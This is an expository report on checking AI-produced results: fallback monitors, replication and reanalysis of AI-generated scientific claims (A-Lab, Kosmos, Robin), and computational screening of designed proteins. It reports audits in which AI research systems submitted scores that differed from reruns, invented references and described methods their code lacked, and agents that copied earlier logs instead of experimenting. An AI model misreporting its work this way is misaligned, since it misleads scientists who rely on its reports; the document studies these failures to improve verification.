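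Using several models can help with omissions. If a plan has to pass in all of them, the relevant risk is that none is adequate. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, for combining arguments in this way. Some people feared that the machine would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The analysis first argued that any such black hole would evaporate almost immediately. If it did not evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have created similar black holes that got stuck inside the Earth and did no damage. If it could lose its charge, it would either grow too slowly to matter or belong to a type that would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

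If each of three arguments has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. But if there is a one in 1,000 chance that all three share a mistake, that figure rises to about one in 1,000. Independence is especially hard to establish if the same AI system wrote all the models, or if different systems learned from the same data.

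Doula and Mühlhäuser use a similar method to restore their guarantee. They calibrate separately for each combination of settings and then apply the most cautious cutoff. The guarantee then holds for every combination they included, but the sets of options get larger and less informative. A company that used any other combination would again have no guarantee.

### Monitoring with a fallback

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter jet passed out during a tight turn over Arizona. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the plane fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under 10 seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio to pull up. A system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the plane out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

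Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance. A main controller, such as a pilot or an AI system, normally operates the machine. A monitor checks whether a simple backup controller could still keep the machine safe, and switches to the backup before it is too late. The monitor has to switch early because failure can become unavoidable before anything has visibly gone wrong. For example, a car moving at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall hasn't crashed yet, but it can't brake in time.

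This arrangement suits untrusted producers because the safety proof covers the monitor and the backup and holds for any main controller. Engineers can therefore replace the AI system without repeating the proof. However, the proof depends on a model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues note that the proof is invalid if the real machine differs significantly from the model.

A monitor can also test the model itself by comparing the tank's level with what the model allows. In the storm, the level after one step is 6.2, while the model allows at most 5.5. The level is still well inside the certified band, but the monitor can already close the inlet valve, eight steps before the tank would overflow. A monitor that only checked whether the level had left the band would react two steps later.

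Platzer describes ModelPlex, a method that derives such monitors from the safety proof and proves them correct. An inaccurate model can cause many false alarms. A real bouncing ball, for example, would trigger the monitor at its first bounce, although nothing dangerous had happened. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that these monitors detect a violation at the earliest possible moment, when the system can still recover if the fallback acts immediately. But the guarantee of recovery also holds only relative to the model. If a burst pipe adds 6 to the tank in one step, the tank overflows before the monitor has anything to compare.

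The fallback also limits the main controller, which can only go where the fallback could still recover. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give a mobile robot several fallback controllers and choose between them according to the situation, which gives the main controller more freedom. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends monitoring from single maneuvers to whole plans. Before a vehicle follows a command, the framework checks whether the vehicle could still reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget.

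Public policy seldom has a comparable fallback. A grid operator can disconnect some customers within seconds to prevent a wider blackout, but a central bank has no setting that is safe in all conditions. It also receives inflation figures weeks late, and its decisions can take more than a year to have their full effect. Monitoring can show that the model behind a policy is wrong, but often only after the policy has done harm.

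### Small and reversible steps

If people respond to a plan, its makers can also introduce it gradually and measure the response. Self-driving cars face a small version of the Lucas critique, because pedestrians behave differently in front of a slow car than one that is speeding up. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with very cautious driving and using conformal prediction to measure how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths. Before each change in the car's driving, the method adds a margin for the change's possible effect on pedestrians. If the measured limit on how far they stray is 1.2 meters and the change could move a pedestrian's path by at most 0.2 meters, the car has to allow for 1.4 meters. It then collects new data before it changes its driving again.

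The guarantee covers every round of this process, including the early ones. But it depends on a limit on how strongly pedestrians react to the car, and that limit could change over time. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may similarly become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them.

*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites a related argument that if a change in economic policy is modest enough, the public may take a long time to notice it, so past patterns can remain a good guide in the meantime. This is plausible for a slightly unusual interest-rate decision, but much less so for a long series of small steps in the same direction or a policy that the government has to announce.

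Reversible steps limit the damage even when nobody knows what is wrong with the model. If the food bank rented the warehouse for three months with an option to extend, the unmentioned bridge closure would cost it at most $27,000 in rent, plus moving costs. The five-year lease would commit it to $540,000, although the owner might charge more for the shorter lease.

A trial can also mislead, because people may respond differently to something they expect to end. A family might save a one-time tax rebate but spend one that it expected every year. Ending a policy also does not always undo its effects. Students who missed a year of lessons while schools were closed will still be behind after the schools reopen.

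## Replication of AI-generated scientific claims

Scientific claims need to be tested against new data, just as a government can use a trial period to learn from people's actual behavior that its model is wrong. When an AI system reports that a drug helps damaged eye cells, no calculation can confirm it, so someone has to treat some cells with the drug and see whether it helps. Scientists usually want a second group to repeat the experiment, since the first may have been careless or lucky.

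### Rerunning, reanalysis and replication

Suppose an AI system analyzes the records of 400 migraine patients and concludes that a vitamin halves the number of attacks. The easiest check is to rerun the original code on the original data. This shows whether the code produces the reported figure, and it can expose missing files, invented numbers and results that change between runs.

A reanalysis uses the same data but a different method. A statistician might keep 30 patients whom the AI system excluded as outliers and find that the effect disappears. Reanalysis can reveal bugs, and it can show that a conclusion depends on one debatable choice.

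Replication tests the claim with new data, for example from another 400 patients. It can show that the original pattern was a coincidence, or that the first team collected its data badly. Reanalysis often misses such faults because it uses the same records. Retraction Watch's *‘Cosmic magnet’ study retracted after cleaning agent wipes away results* describes an example from human research. In 2022, a team reported that an alloy had unexpected and valuable magnetic properties. The researchers could not repeat the result and discovered that oxidation from a cleaning product had contaminated their original samples.

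Replications also differ in how much of the original experiment they change. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes repeatability, reproducibility and robustness. Roughly, a result is repeatable if the same laboratory gets it again, reproducible if another laboratory does, and robust if it holds under a range of conditions. A robot that repeats its own procedure on the same machine may show only that the machine is precise. In one test of published statements, researchers found evidence of repeatability for 43, but of reproducibility or robustness for only 22.

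### Why one positive result may not be enough

AI systems can propose far more hypotheses than people can, and most of them may be wrong. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1 percent are true. Researchers test each one with 80 percent power, which means that a true hypothesis has an 80 percent chance of passing. The false-positive rate is 5 percent, so one false hypothesis in 20 also passes. The results are:

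- 80 of the 100 true hypotheses pass.
- 495 of the 9,900 false hypotheses pass.

Only 80 of the 575 positive results, or 14 percent, are true. If an independent team replicates all 575 with the same power and false-positive rate, 64 true hypotheses and about 25 false ones pass again, which raises the true share to about 72 percent. A second replication would raise it to about 98 percent, but almost half of the 100 true hypotheses would have failed one of the three tests.

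Rerunning the code would not improve these odds. If the original tests were done competently, a rerun would reproduce all 575 positive results, and still only 14 percent of them would be true.

The same calculation is shorter with odds. The odds that a hypothesis is true start at 1 to 99. A positive test is 16 times as likely for a true hypothesis as for a false one (80 percent against 5 percent), so it multiplies the odds by 16, giving 16 to 99. A positive replication multiplies them by 16 again, giving 256 to 99.

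The second multiplication is valid only if the two tests fail independently. Suppose 100 of the 495 false results come from a contaminated chemical, and the second team buys it from the same supplier. Those 100 pass again, along with about 20 of the other false results and 64 true ones, so the share of true results rises only to about 35 percent.

The 1 percent is also an assumption. If 20 percent of a system's hypotheses were true, 80 percent of the positive results would be true even before replication. Better hypotheses can therefore help as much as an extra round of experiments. But a user who doesn't know how many ideas the system tried, or how it chose them, has no good way to estimate what share of its hypotheses are true.

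### Rerunning the work behind AI-written papers

Many AI-written papers fail checks that require no new data. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) audited 75 papers from five AI research systems. Each system wrote three papers on each of five software problems, such as reducing the cost of moving data between cloud servers. The audit checked whether each paper's reported score matched a rerun, its program broke the rules of the task, its references existed, and its text described what the code did.

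| System | Scores that matched a rerun | Papers that broke task rules | Invented references | Papers that matched their code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

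The score check left out one of the five problems because its scores depend on the speed of the computer.

Some of the mismatches would mislead even a careful reader. One AI Scientist-v2 paper reported a score of 25.39 from a different version of the program than the one submitted, which scored 22.79. A DeepScientist paper treated higher values as better on a metric where lower was better, so the worst result looked like the best. Even ScientistOne had one serious failure. Its paper described a solver guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing method with no language model.

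Meng and colleagues designed both ScientistOne and the audit, and they built ScientistOne to keep the kind of records that the audit checks. Its lead is therefore unsurprising, although human reviewers confirmed every problem that the first three checks flagged. The comparison is also unfair to AI Scientist-v2 in two columns. It was designed for a different kind of research, and Meng and colleagues attribute most of its rule violations to how they adapted it.

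For these software problems, a rerun comes close to settling the main claim, because that claim is about a program's score on a fixed test. But reviewers can rerun only what the researchers release. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research in *Autonomous Research Agents*. Of these, 83 percent had public code, but only 38 percent came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a particular run. Nine could run experiments and use the results to choose the next ones without a person, but Ding and colleagues found external validation inside that loop for only one, which predates today's language models.

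### A-Lab and the 41 new materials

In 2023, A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, spent 17 days mixing and heating powders to make crystals that computer databases predicted to be stable. The team reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts (Chemistry World, 2024). They used AI models both to choose the recipes and to determine whether each attempt had worked.

A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. Crystals scatter X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how their atoms are arranged. Software then adjusts a model of the crystal until the calculated pattern fits the measured one, a process called Rietveld refinement. This is difficult because a powder may contain several compounds, and different structures can produce nearly the same pattern.

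In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 43 claimed products, two of which had required human help, and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In their view, the automated refinements were unreliable and had misidentified most of the products, and the few correctly identified products were materials that other chemists had already reported.

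Leeman and colleagues' second objection was that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with disordered crystal structures. In table salt, for example, potassium atoms can replace some of the sodium atoms at random, and chemists regard the result as a mixture of two familiar salts. A database that can only represent ordered crystals might instead list a compound in which sodium and potassium alternate regularly, and this compound would count as new.

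They also criticized the logic of the test. If a chemist heats the elements X, Y and Z to make XYZ, a good fit to the pattern expected for XYZ is not enough. The chemist also has to rule out XY, XZ, YZ, leftover ingredients and every other known compound that could plausibly form. A checker that looks only for signs of success cannot detect these alternatives.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the laboratory, had already replied to early criticism in December 2023. He agreed that a person could do better refinements but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. He also supplied more data to support the identifications.

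In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues removed one compound because it had been in the AI models' training data by mistake. They refined the diffraction patterns of the other 40 by hand, confirmed 36 and classed four as inconclusive. They also wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The paper's title originally included "novel materials", according to University of Minnesota's *Collaborative breakthrough AI research involving Assistant Professor Chris Bartel published in Nature*, but now says "inorganic materials". The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), gives a success rate of 36 out of 57, or 63 percent.

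The correction did not settle what counts as success. The corrected paper accepts a partially disordered version of a target as the target, arguing that the databases cannot represent disorder. Leeman and colleagues argue that if a predicted compound differs from a known one only in being ordered, the experimenters have to prove that the order is real. Szymanski and colleagues reply that in all 36 cases they could fit the measured pattern well only by including the target. This is good evidence that the powder contained something with roughly the target's structure, but much weaker evidence that A-Lab made a material chemists did not already have, which the corrected paper no longer claims.

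Both sides were mostly reanalyzing the same diffraction patterns. Remaking the powders and repeating the measurement would probably produce the same ambiguous patterns. Chemists would learn more from a different measurement, such as neutron diffraction, which can often distinguish atoms that are hard to tell apart with X-rays.

### Kosmos and the reuse of data

Kosmos, an AI system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a broad question, works for up to 12 hours and writes reports that cite a source or an analysis for every statement. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists check 102 statements from three reports. The scientists, who did not see the code or papers Kosmos had cited, marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support in the literature.

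They judged 79.4 percent of the statements accurate. The rate was 85.5 percent (47 of 55) for statements based on data analysis, 82.1 percent (23 of 28) for statements from the literature, and 57.9 percent (11 of 19) for statements that combined the two into an interpretation. With only 19 interpretive statements, the true rate for that type could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 percent. Readers usually want interpretations from a scientific report, so the low rate for that type matters more than the overall figure suggests.

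Mitchener and colleagues also describe three Kosmos findings that match work by human researchers. In one, Kosmos analyzed chemicals in the brains of 17 mice, some of which had been in a cold, hibernation-like state. Nine of its top 15 chemicals were also in the human team's top 15, and the sizes of the changes were almost identical. This is a successful reanalysis, since both analyses used the same measurements. Kosmos also tried to rule out a rival explanation, but Mitchener and colleagues note that this was impossible because the data recorded how much of each chemical was present, not how fast the brain was making it.

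Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested hypotheses from Kosmos about radiation and cancer without involving its makers. They compared each hypothesis with random alternatives. For example, if Kosmos proposed that a set of five genes predicts an outcome, they drew 10,000 random sets of five genes and counted how many predicted it equally well.

The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation. About 76 percent of the random gene sets did at least as well as the genes Kosmos named, so Nusrat and Nusrat called the hypothesis false. "Unsupported" would be more accurate, because they had only four cell types, too few for any result to be convincing in either direction. Four items can be ranked in 24 ways, so even a perfect match or reversal would occur by chance one time in 12.

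The second hypothesis named two genes that might predict how breast cancer cells respond. One did no better than many random genes. The other, CDO1, did better than all but 0.39 percent of them, and Nusrat and Nusrat counted it as a well-supported discovery, which seems too generous. If Kosmos picked CDO1 after comparing thousands of genes in the same 16 groups of cells, a result this good is unremarkable, because about 39 in every 10,000 random genes would do at least as well. Testing CDO1 on cells that Kosmos had never analyzed would be much fairer.

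The third hypothesis was that 12 genes could predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. The set ranked patients better than 98 percent of random gene sets by one measure, but by another, 37 percent of random sets separated the patients at least as strongly. Nusrat and Nusrat considered this hypothesis plausible but uncertain. They acknowledge that they used the same datasets as Kosmos, so their audit can expose weak patterns but cannot replicate strong ones.

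### Robin and Co-Scientist

Researchers tested ideas from two other systems on living cells. *Nature* published papers on both systems in May 2026, Robin from the research organization FutureHouse and Co-Scientist from Google DeepMind.

Robin searched for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed helping certain retinal cells clear away debris. People carried out the physical experiments, according to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025). They tested ten molecules that Robin had suggested, and Robin's analysis of the results identified one that worked. Robin then proposed measuring gene activity in the treated cells, which showed that the molecule increased the activity of a gene for a pump that removes fats. In a second round of tests, the best candidate was ripasudil, a drug that doctors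 already use for glaucoma. The *Nature* paper adds tests in primary human retinal stem cells and a second possible treatment, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm.

Co-Scientist suggested drugs for acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. According to *XScientist* (2026), experts selected five of the candidates, and three of the five inhibited leukemia cells in preliminary tests. The researchers used four leukemia cell lines and one comparison line, and repeated the dose measurements in three independent experiments. Because experts chose the five drugs, the result reflects their judgment as well as the system's suggestions.

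These repetitions produced new data, so they are stronger evidence than another look at an old dataset, and they make it less likely that the original results came from a lucky measurement. But the original teams and their collaborators ran them and may share methods and supplies, so a repetition by a laboratory with no connection to either project would be a better test. Even a drug that reliably kills leukemia cells in a dish may not help a patient. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about both papers, notes that the proposed treatments still need preclinical and clinical tests.

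*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, July 2026) reviewed these and similar results. In every case, people had chosen the problem and carried out the physical experiments. The review found no verified example of an AI system making a new discovery and confirming it experimentally by itself. In at least one celebrated case, the AI system had worked out a mechanism that a human laboratory had already established but not yet published. That makes the result less original but more credible, because the laboratory's experiments also support it.

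### AI systems as replicators

AI systems that can do research might also be able to check it. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 93 tasks from 12 areas of science, each requiring them to turn a published claim into a working computation and produce evidence that others could verify. The best of ten agent configurations fully reproduced 13 of the 93 claims, or 14 percent, and none fully succeeded on 71 of the tasks. The agents often built plausible models and ran the right simulations, but they were worst at validating the results.

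When an agent can reproduce few true claims, its failure to reproduce a claim is only weak evidence that the claim is false. If a claim has a 50 percent chance of being true, and the agent can reproduce 14 percent of true claims and no false ones, a failure lowers that chance only to 46 percent. A success would be much stronger evidence that the claim is true, provided the agent did not copy the published answer.

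Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, built simulated worlds with invented laws of nature and asked an AI system to discover the laws by experiment. When logs from earlier attempts were visible, the AI agents sometimes read them instead of doing new experiments. Repeated attempts were therefore no longer independent, and Rowstron and Chadha had to isolate each run. An AI replicator with access to the original paper, its data and its code could do the same, and ten agreeing runs might then provide only as much evidence as one experiment.

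A perfect check on a scientific claim would require already knowing the true laws. Rowstron and Chadha could grade every law proposed for their simulated worlds because they had written the laws themselves, about five for each world. GPT-5.5 found all five in the chemistry world, but neither it nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three in the worlds of ecology, physics and genetics. The grading gave credit for correct laws but did not penalize false ones, so a system that proposed three true laws and two false ones would score the same as one that proposed only the three true ones. The second system would be much more useful to a scientist who has to test every proposal in a real laboratory.

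### Whether replication is the only real check

Other kinds of evidence can shift the odds that an empirical claim is true as much as a second experiment can, so replication isn't the only way to justify confidence in the claim, though some scientists treat it as the only certificate. Strictly speaking, replication isn't a certificate at all, because it usually means doing most of the original work again.

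A well-established mechanism can sometimes settle a claim without replication. If an AI system claims to have designed a machine that produces more energy than it uses, nobody needs to build a second machine, because the claim contradicts physics that people have tested for centuries. Mechanisms can also support a claim. In the earlier example, raising the share of true hypotheses from 1 to 20 percent did slightly more to make a claim credible than a replication did. But the mechanism has to be known independently. Nusrat and Nusrat warn that systems like Kosmos write fluent explanations even when the evidence is weak, and an explanation that a language model can produce for any pattern doesn't make a particular pattern more likely to be real. A mechanism is more credible when it predicts something else and someone checks the prediction. Robin's gene-activity experiment is a modest example.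 The researchers were looking for any change that might explain the effect, so the experiment suggested a mechanism more than it tested one.

Triangulation means studying the same question with methods that are prone to different errors. Researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer without randomly assigning people to smoke for decades. They compared lung cancer patients with healthy people, followed smokers and nonsmokers for years, and painted tar on mice. Each method had weaknesses, but no single mistake could easily explain all the results. When the main worry is a systematic error, triangulation can be better than replication. For example, a different kind of measurement could resolve the ambiguity in the A-Lab results, which an exact repeat of the experiments could reproduce.

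Natural experiments are useful where researchers cannot intervene. According to one of the Kosmos reports, high levels of a certain protein in the blood may reduce scarring of the heart. Researchers can't easily raise that protein in thousands of people, but some people inherit gene variants that raise it. If those variants are inherited roughly at random, comparing the hearts of people with and without them resembles a randomized trial. The comparison fails if the same gene also affects the heart in some other way. Better statistics or a second study of the same variants may not detect that problem.

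Evidence chains are the closest of these alternatives to a certificate. Under the standard that Meng and colleagues propose, every number must trace back to a log, every description of a method to code, and every citation to a real paper that supports the claim. ScientistOne's own checker found a matching log entry for 627 of 639 numerical claims in its papers. Such chains are easy to inspect and would have prevented most of the failures in the audit. But they only go back as far as the recorded data, so they would not reveal that a cleaning product had contaminated a sample before it was measured.

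Replication is therefore one of several good ways to learn whether a claim is true. It is most useful when chance is the most likely source of error, as with a pattern that an AI system found by searching through thousands of possibilities. Checking a claim without new data is much harder than checking it without replication, because studies of mechanisms, triangulation and natural experiments all depend on observations beyond those that suggested the claim.

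### Who pays for verification

Suppose generating a hypothesis and testing it on existing data costs $10, and replicating a positive result in a laboratory costs $20,000. The 10,000 hypotheses then cost $100,000, and the 575 replications cost $11.5 million, or about $180,000 for each of the 64 true findings that survive. Doubling the number of hypotheses would cost the producer another $100,000 and everyone else another $11.5 million in replications.

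Much of this work now falls to volunteers who are concerned enough to do it. A-Lab made its powders in 17 days. Seven chemists at Princeton and University College London analyzed the products one by one, and the correction appeared more than two years after the original paper. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Volunteers will not be able to keep up with many laboratories that work at that speed.

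Producers could pay for replication themselves. In the example, only about 89 of the 575 positive results would pass, so a producer that paid $20,000 per attempt would break even only if each success was worth about $130,000. Having to pay would give producers a strong reason to filter out weak claims first, but it would also keep small research groups from publishing unlikely but important ideas. A laboratory that depends on the producer's money might also be reluctant to report failures, so someone other than the producer would have to choose the laboratory.

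Users of a scientific claim already pay to replicate it when the stakes are high enough. A drug company is likely to repeat a key experiment before spending millions on development, because it would bear the loss if the claim were false. But it may have no reason to publish a failed replication, and competitors could then waste money on the same claim. A published replication benefits everyone in the field, including those who paid nothing, which is an argument for public funding.

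*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes automated laboratories that would repeat selected experiments, update the probability of each claim and publish every outcome, including failures and inconclusive results. If robots reduced the cost of a replication to $500, checking all 575 results would cost less than $300,000. The laboratories would need different equipment and analysis software from those used in the original experiments, since A-Lab's problems began when its software analyzed results incorrectly. Faster robots would do little to shorten trials in patients.

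For now, more money is going into producing discoveries than into checking them. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that Lila Sciences has raised about $500 million for robotic laboratories and that Periodic Labs raised $300 million in its first round, while several of the best-funded efforts have published little peer-reviewed validation. Funders could start by replicating only the claims that someone is about to act on. Unused false claims do little harm, but an AI system that reads the literature to generate its next 10,000 hypotheses may use all of them.

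## Computational validation of designed molecules, materials and machines

Laboratory tests take time and money, so people who design molecules, materials and machines usually test most of their candidates on a computer first. A surrogate is a computed score that replaces a physical test. The hit rate is the share of physically tested candidates that have the claimed property.

A surrogate resembles a certificate in that anyone can rerun the scoring program and confirm a candidate's reported score. But a high score doesn't prove that a protein will block a virus, which is what a patient needs. A good surrogate works as a filter. Candidates that pass are more likely to be good than those that fail, but any particular candidate that passes may still be useless.

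### From a computed design to a measured protein

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a virus or a cancer cell. Researchers often design new binders in five steps:

1. A program such as RFdiffusion generates a three-dimensional shape that fits against part of the target, and another program chooses a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape.
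2. A separate model, such as AlphaFold3, takes the sequence and predicts how the new protein will sit against the target.
3. The designers discard every candidate whose prediction misses certain thresholds.
4. A laboratory makes the remaining proteins from DNA that codes for them, using cells or cell extracts.
5. The laboratory measures whether each protein binds.

*Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design*, which presents a program called Genie 3, uses typical thresholds. A design must meet three conditions to count as successful. AlphaFold3's confidence in the shape must be above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its smallest estimated error in placing the two proteins relative to each other must be under 1.5 angstroms (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a meter). The predicted arrangement must differ from the designed one by less than 2.5 angstroms on average. The paper acknowledges that this filter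 has "high false positive rates".

Comparing the designed and predicted arrangements can catch mistakes. *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* describes a design that attached to the right part of a coronavirus protein at the wrong angle. AlphaFold3, which came out after the design work, correctly predicted the actual angle, so a comparison with its prediction would have ruled out the design.

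For the last step, laboratories often use surface plasmon resonance. They fix the designed protein to a sensor and wash the target over it at increasing concentrations. If the target sticks, it changes how the surface reflects light. Laboratories report the strength of binding as the concentration at which target molecules occupy half of the binding sites, so a lower number means tighter binding.

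### Hit rates and what they depend on

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports laboratory evidence of binding to five targets. GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes with general reasoning and code. Specialized models then supplied the sequences and chose which candidates to test, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9 percent) bound to their targets. Eighteen of the 35 bound to IL-17A and only one to TrkA, according to the Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

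In a second experiment, OpenAI's partner Onava tested 182 new versions of the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. This time 70 percent bound, but redesigning part of an existing antibody is easier than inventing a binder.

OpenAI reports that an internal model scored 43.7 percent on a benchmark of protein shapes, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. These percentages come from computed scores, not laboratory tests. In an earlier article, *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, OpenAI called such evaluations "often of limited value" because better scores may not mean more useful proteins.

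*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a larger test, run by Anthropic. Two Claude models received a 16,000-word protocol and a list of targets. They chose where on each target the designs should bind, ran open-source design programs and delivered 30 ranked designs per target in each campaign. Two contract laboratories made and measured the proteins without knowing which model had designed each one. On the 15 targets with usable measurements, 354 of 1,320 designs (27 percent) bound.

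The success rate varied widely between targets. For TREM2, a receptor on human cells, 72 of 90 designs bound, while for a bacterial protein called MBP none of 90 did. The scores were of little use in predicting these differences. Designs for the three least successful targets had median scores of 0.68 to 0.70, compared with 0.72 for VEGF-A, where 54 of 90 bound. A user with one untested design for a new target therefore can't assume that it has the average 27 percent chance of success.

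*One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) reports success rates from 10 to 100 percent. *Agent-guided de novo design of nanobody binders against a novel cancer target* explains that such figures are hard to compare because studies define a hit differently, choose easier or harder targets, and filter designs more or less strictly before testing. 凤凰网 compares GPT-6.2's 10.9 percent with the 19 percent in the original RFdiffusion paper, but that difference alone doesn't show which method is better.

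Open competitions allow a somewhat fairer comparison, because one laboratory tests all the entries in the same way. 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound the protein RBX1, compared with 9 of 245 competition entries. Claude's success rate on EGFR, a common cancer target, was not clearly different from the competition entries' rate. Claude had an advantage because its reading list included reports on four of the six competitions that Shanehsazzadeh used for comparison.

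Physical measurements can be wrong too. The two laboratories agreed on 89 percent of the designs that both measured. Some disagreements arose because the laboratories presented the proteins differently. Which designs counted as binders also depended on a rule written after the results came in.

Even imperfect filters save a lot of work. Early projects tested 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders, while recent ones find them among tens or hundreds. In the three largest Claude campaigns, 49 percent of the top-ranked designs bound, compared with 28 percent of all designs. A laboratory that can run only five tests per target should clearly use the ranking.

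### What binding leaves untested

A protein can bind to a target without doing anything useful. A drug may need to stop the target from binding to its natural partner, which has to be tested separately. Adaptyv Bio's *EGFR competition 2*, a dataset from a competition to design EGFR binders, reports how well the designs block EGFR's natural partner. Shanehsazzadeh did not test any of the Claude designs for function.

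The protein should also not bind to other molecules. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* describes a test of designs for 127 targets against the full set of targets. The test found intended binding for 115 targets, but unintended binding for all 127. Tamarind Bio's *How validated are de novo binders really?* adds that a candidate drug must be stable, possible to produce and unlikely to provoke an immune reaction. Toxicity and large-scale manufacture require further tests, and some problems may appear only in patients.

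Designed molecules can also be hard to test in animals. Only 2 of 36 Claude designs that bound human PD-L1, a target of cancer drugs, also bound the mouse version, both weakly. Tests in ordinary mice could therefore show little about whether the other 34 work, although they might still show some toxic effects.

An independent competition, Bits to Binders, tested function directly (Kosonocky, Abel and colleagues, 2026, *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs*). Twenty-eight teams designed binders for CD20, a protein on lymphoma cells. The organizers built each binder into a receptor on human T cells, a type of immune cell, and grew the T cells for two weeks with and without lymphoma cells to see which T cells multiplied.

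Of the 12,000 designs, 707 (5.9 percent) made the T cells at least twice as abundant in the presence of lymphoma cells. The teams' hit rates ranged from 0.6 to 38.4 percent. When the organizers retested ten of the best designs individually, seven worked in tests of growth and immune signaling. Four of these specifically killed cells carrying CD20, three measurably bound CD20 as isolated proteins, and two did both. The organizers note that a binder may fold differently outside the receptor, so a design that fails the binding test may still bind CD20.

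Each team had ranked its own designs, but none of the rankings correlated positively and significantly with success, and for two teams the lower-ranked designs did significantly better. Kosonocky and colleagues suggest that moderate binding may work best in these cells, since very tight binding can exhaust them. If so, even a perfect prediction of binding strength would have selected the wrong designs. Dozic and Lareau (2026) write in their commentary on the competition, *Crowdsourcing functional cell therapy binders from generative artificial intelligence*, that the therapeutic value of such small binders is still unknown.

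### Which scores predict binding

Overath and colleagues, in *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, compared more than 200 computed features of 3,766 designs that laboratories had already tested. They judged each feature by its average precision, which measures how well ranking designs by that feature puts binders at the top of the list. A perfect ranking has an average precision of 1, and a random one has an average precision of about the hit rate.

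The best predictors described the interface where the two proteins meet. One of these, AlphaFold3's ipSAE score, had 1.4 times the average precision of ipAE, an older, widely used measure. Adding physical properties, such as how closely the two surfaces fit together, improved the predictions further, but performance still varied by target.

A score for the protein's own shape is much less informative. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* found that the predicted shapes of failed coronavirus binders scored about as well as those of proven binders.

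Different predictors also favor different designs. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) had several models each pick their top 1 percent from a large set of tested designs, and the models mostly found different binders. Accepting any design that at least one model picks finds more of the binders, while requiring several models to agree discards most of them.

### The best of 10,000

Selecting the candidate with the highest score introduces a further error, even if the scores are right on average. Suppose 10,000 candidates differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the true quality plus random noise of the same size. Both follow a bell curve. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 10,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about

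3.85 × 1.41 ≈ 5.4

Half of the variation in scores comes from quality and half from noise, so on average only half of the winner's lead is real. Its expected quality is about 2.7, which is much lower than its score but still excellent, since fewer than four in 1,000 candidates are that good. The gap between score and quality grows with the size of the search. The best of a million candidates would score about 6.9 and have an expected quality of 3.4.

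A second score helps if its errors are independent of the first. Averaging the two halves the variance of the noise, from 1 to 0.5. If *v* is the variance of the noise that remains, the expected quality of the winner is

3.85 / √(1 + *v*)

Two models that learned from the same data tend to misjudge the same unusual proteins. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their predictions reduces *v* only to 0.9.

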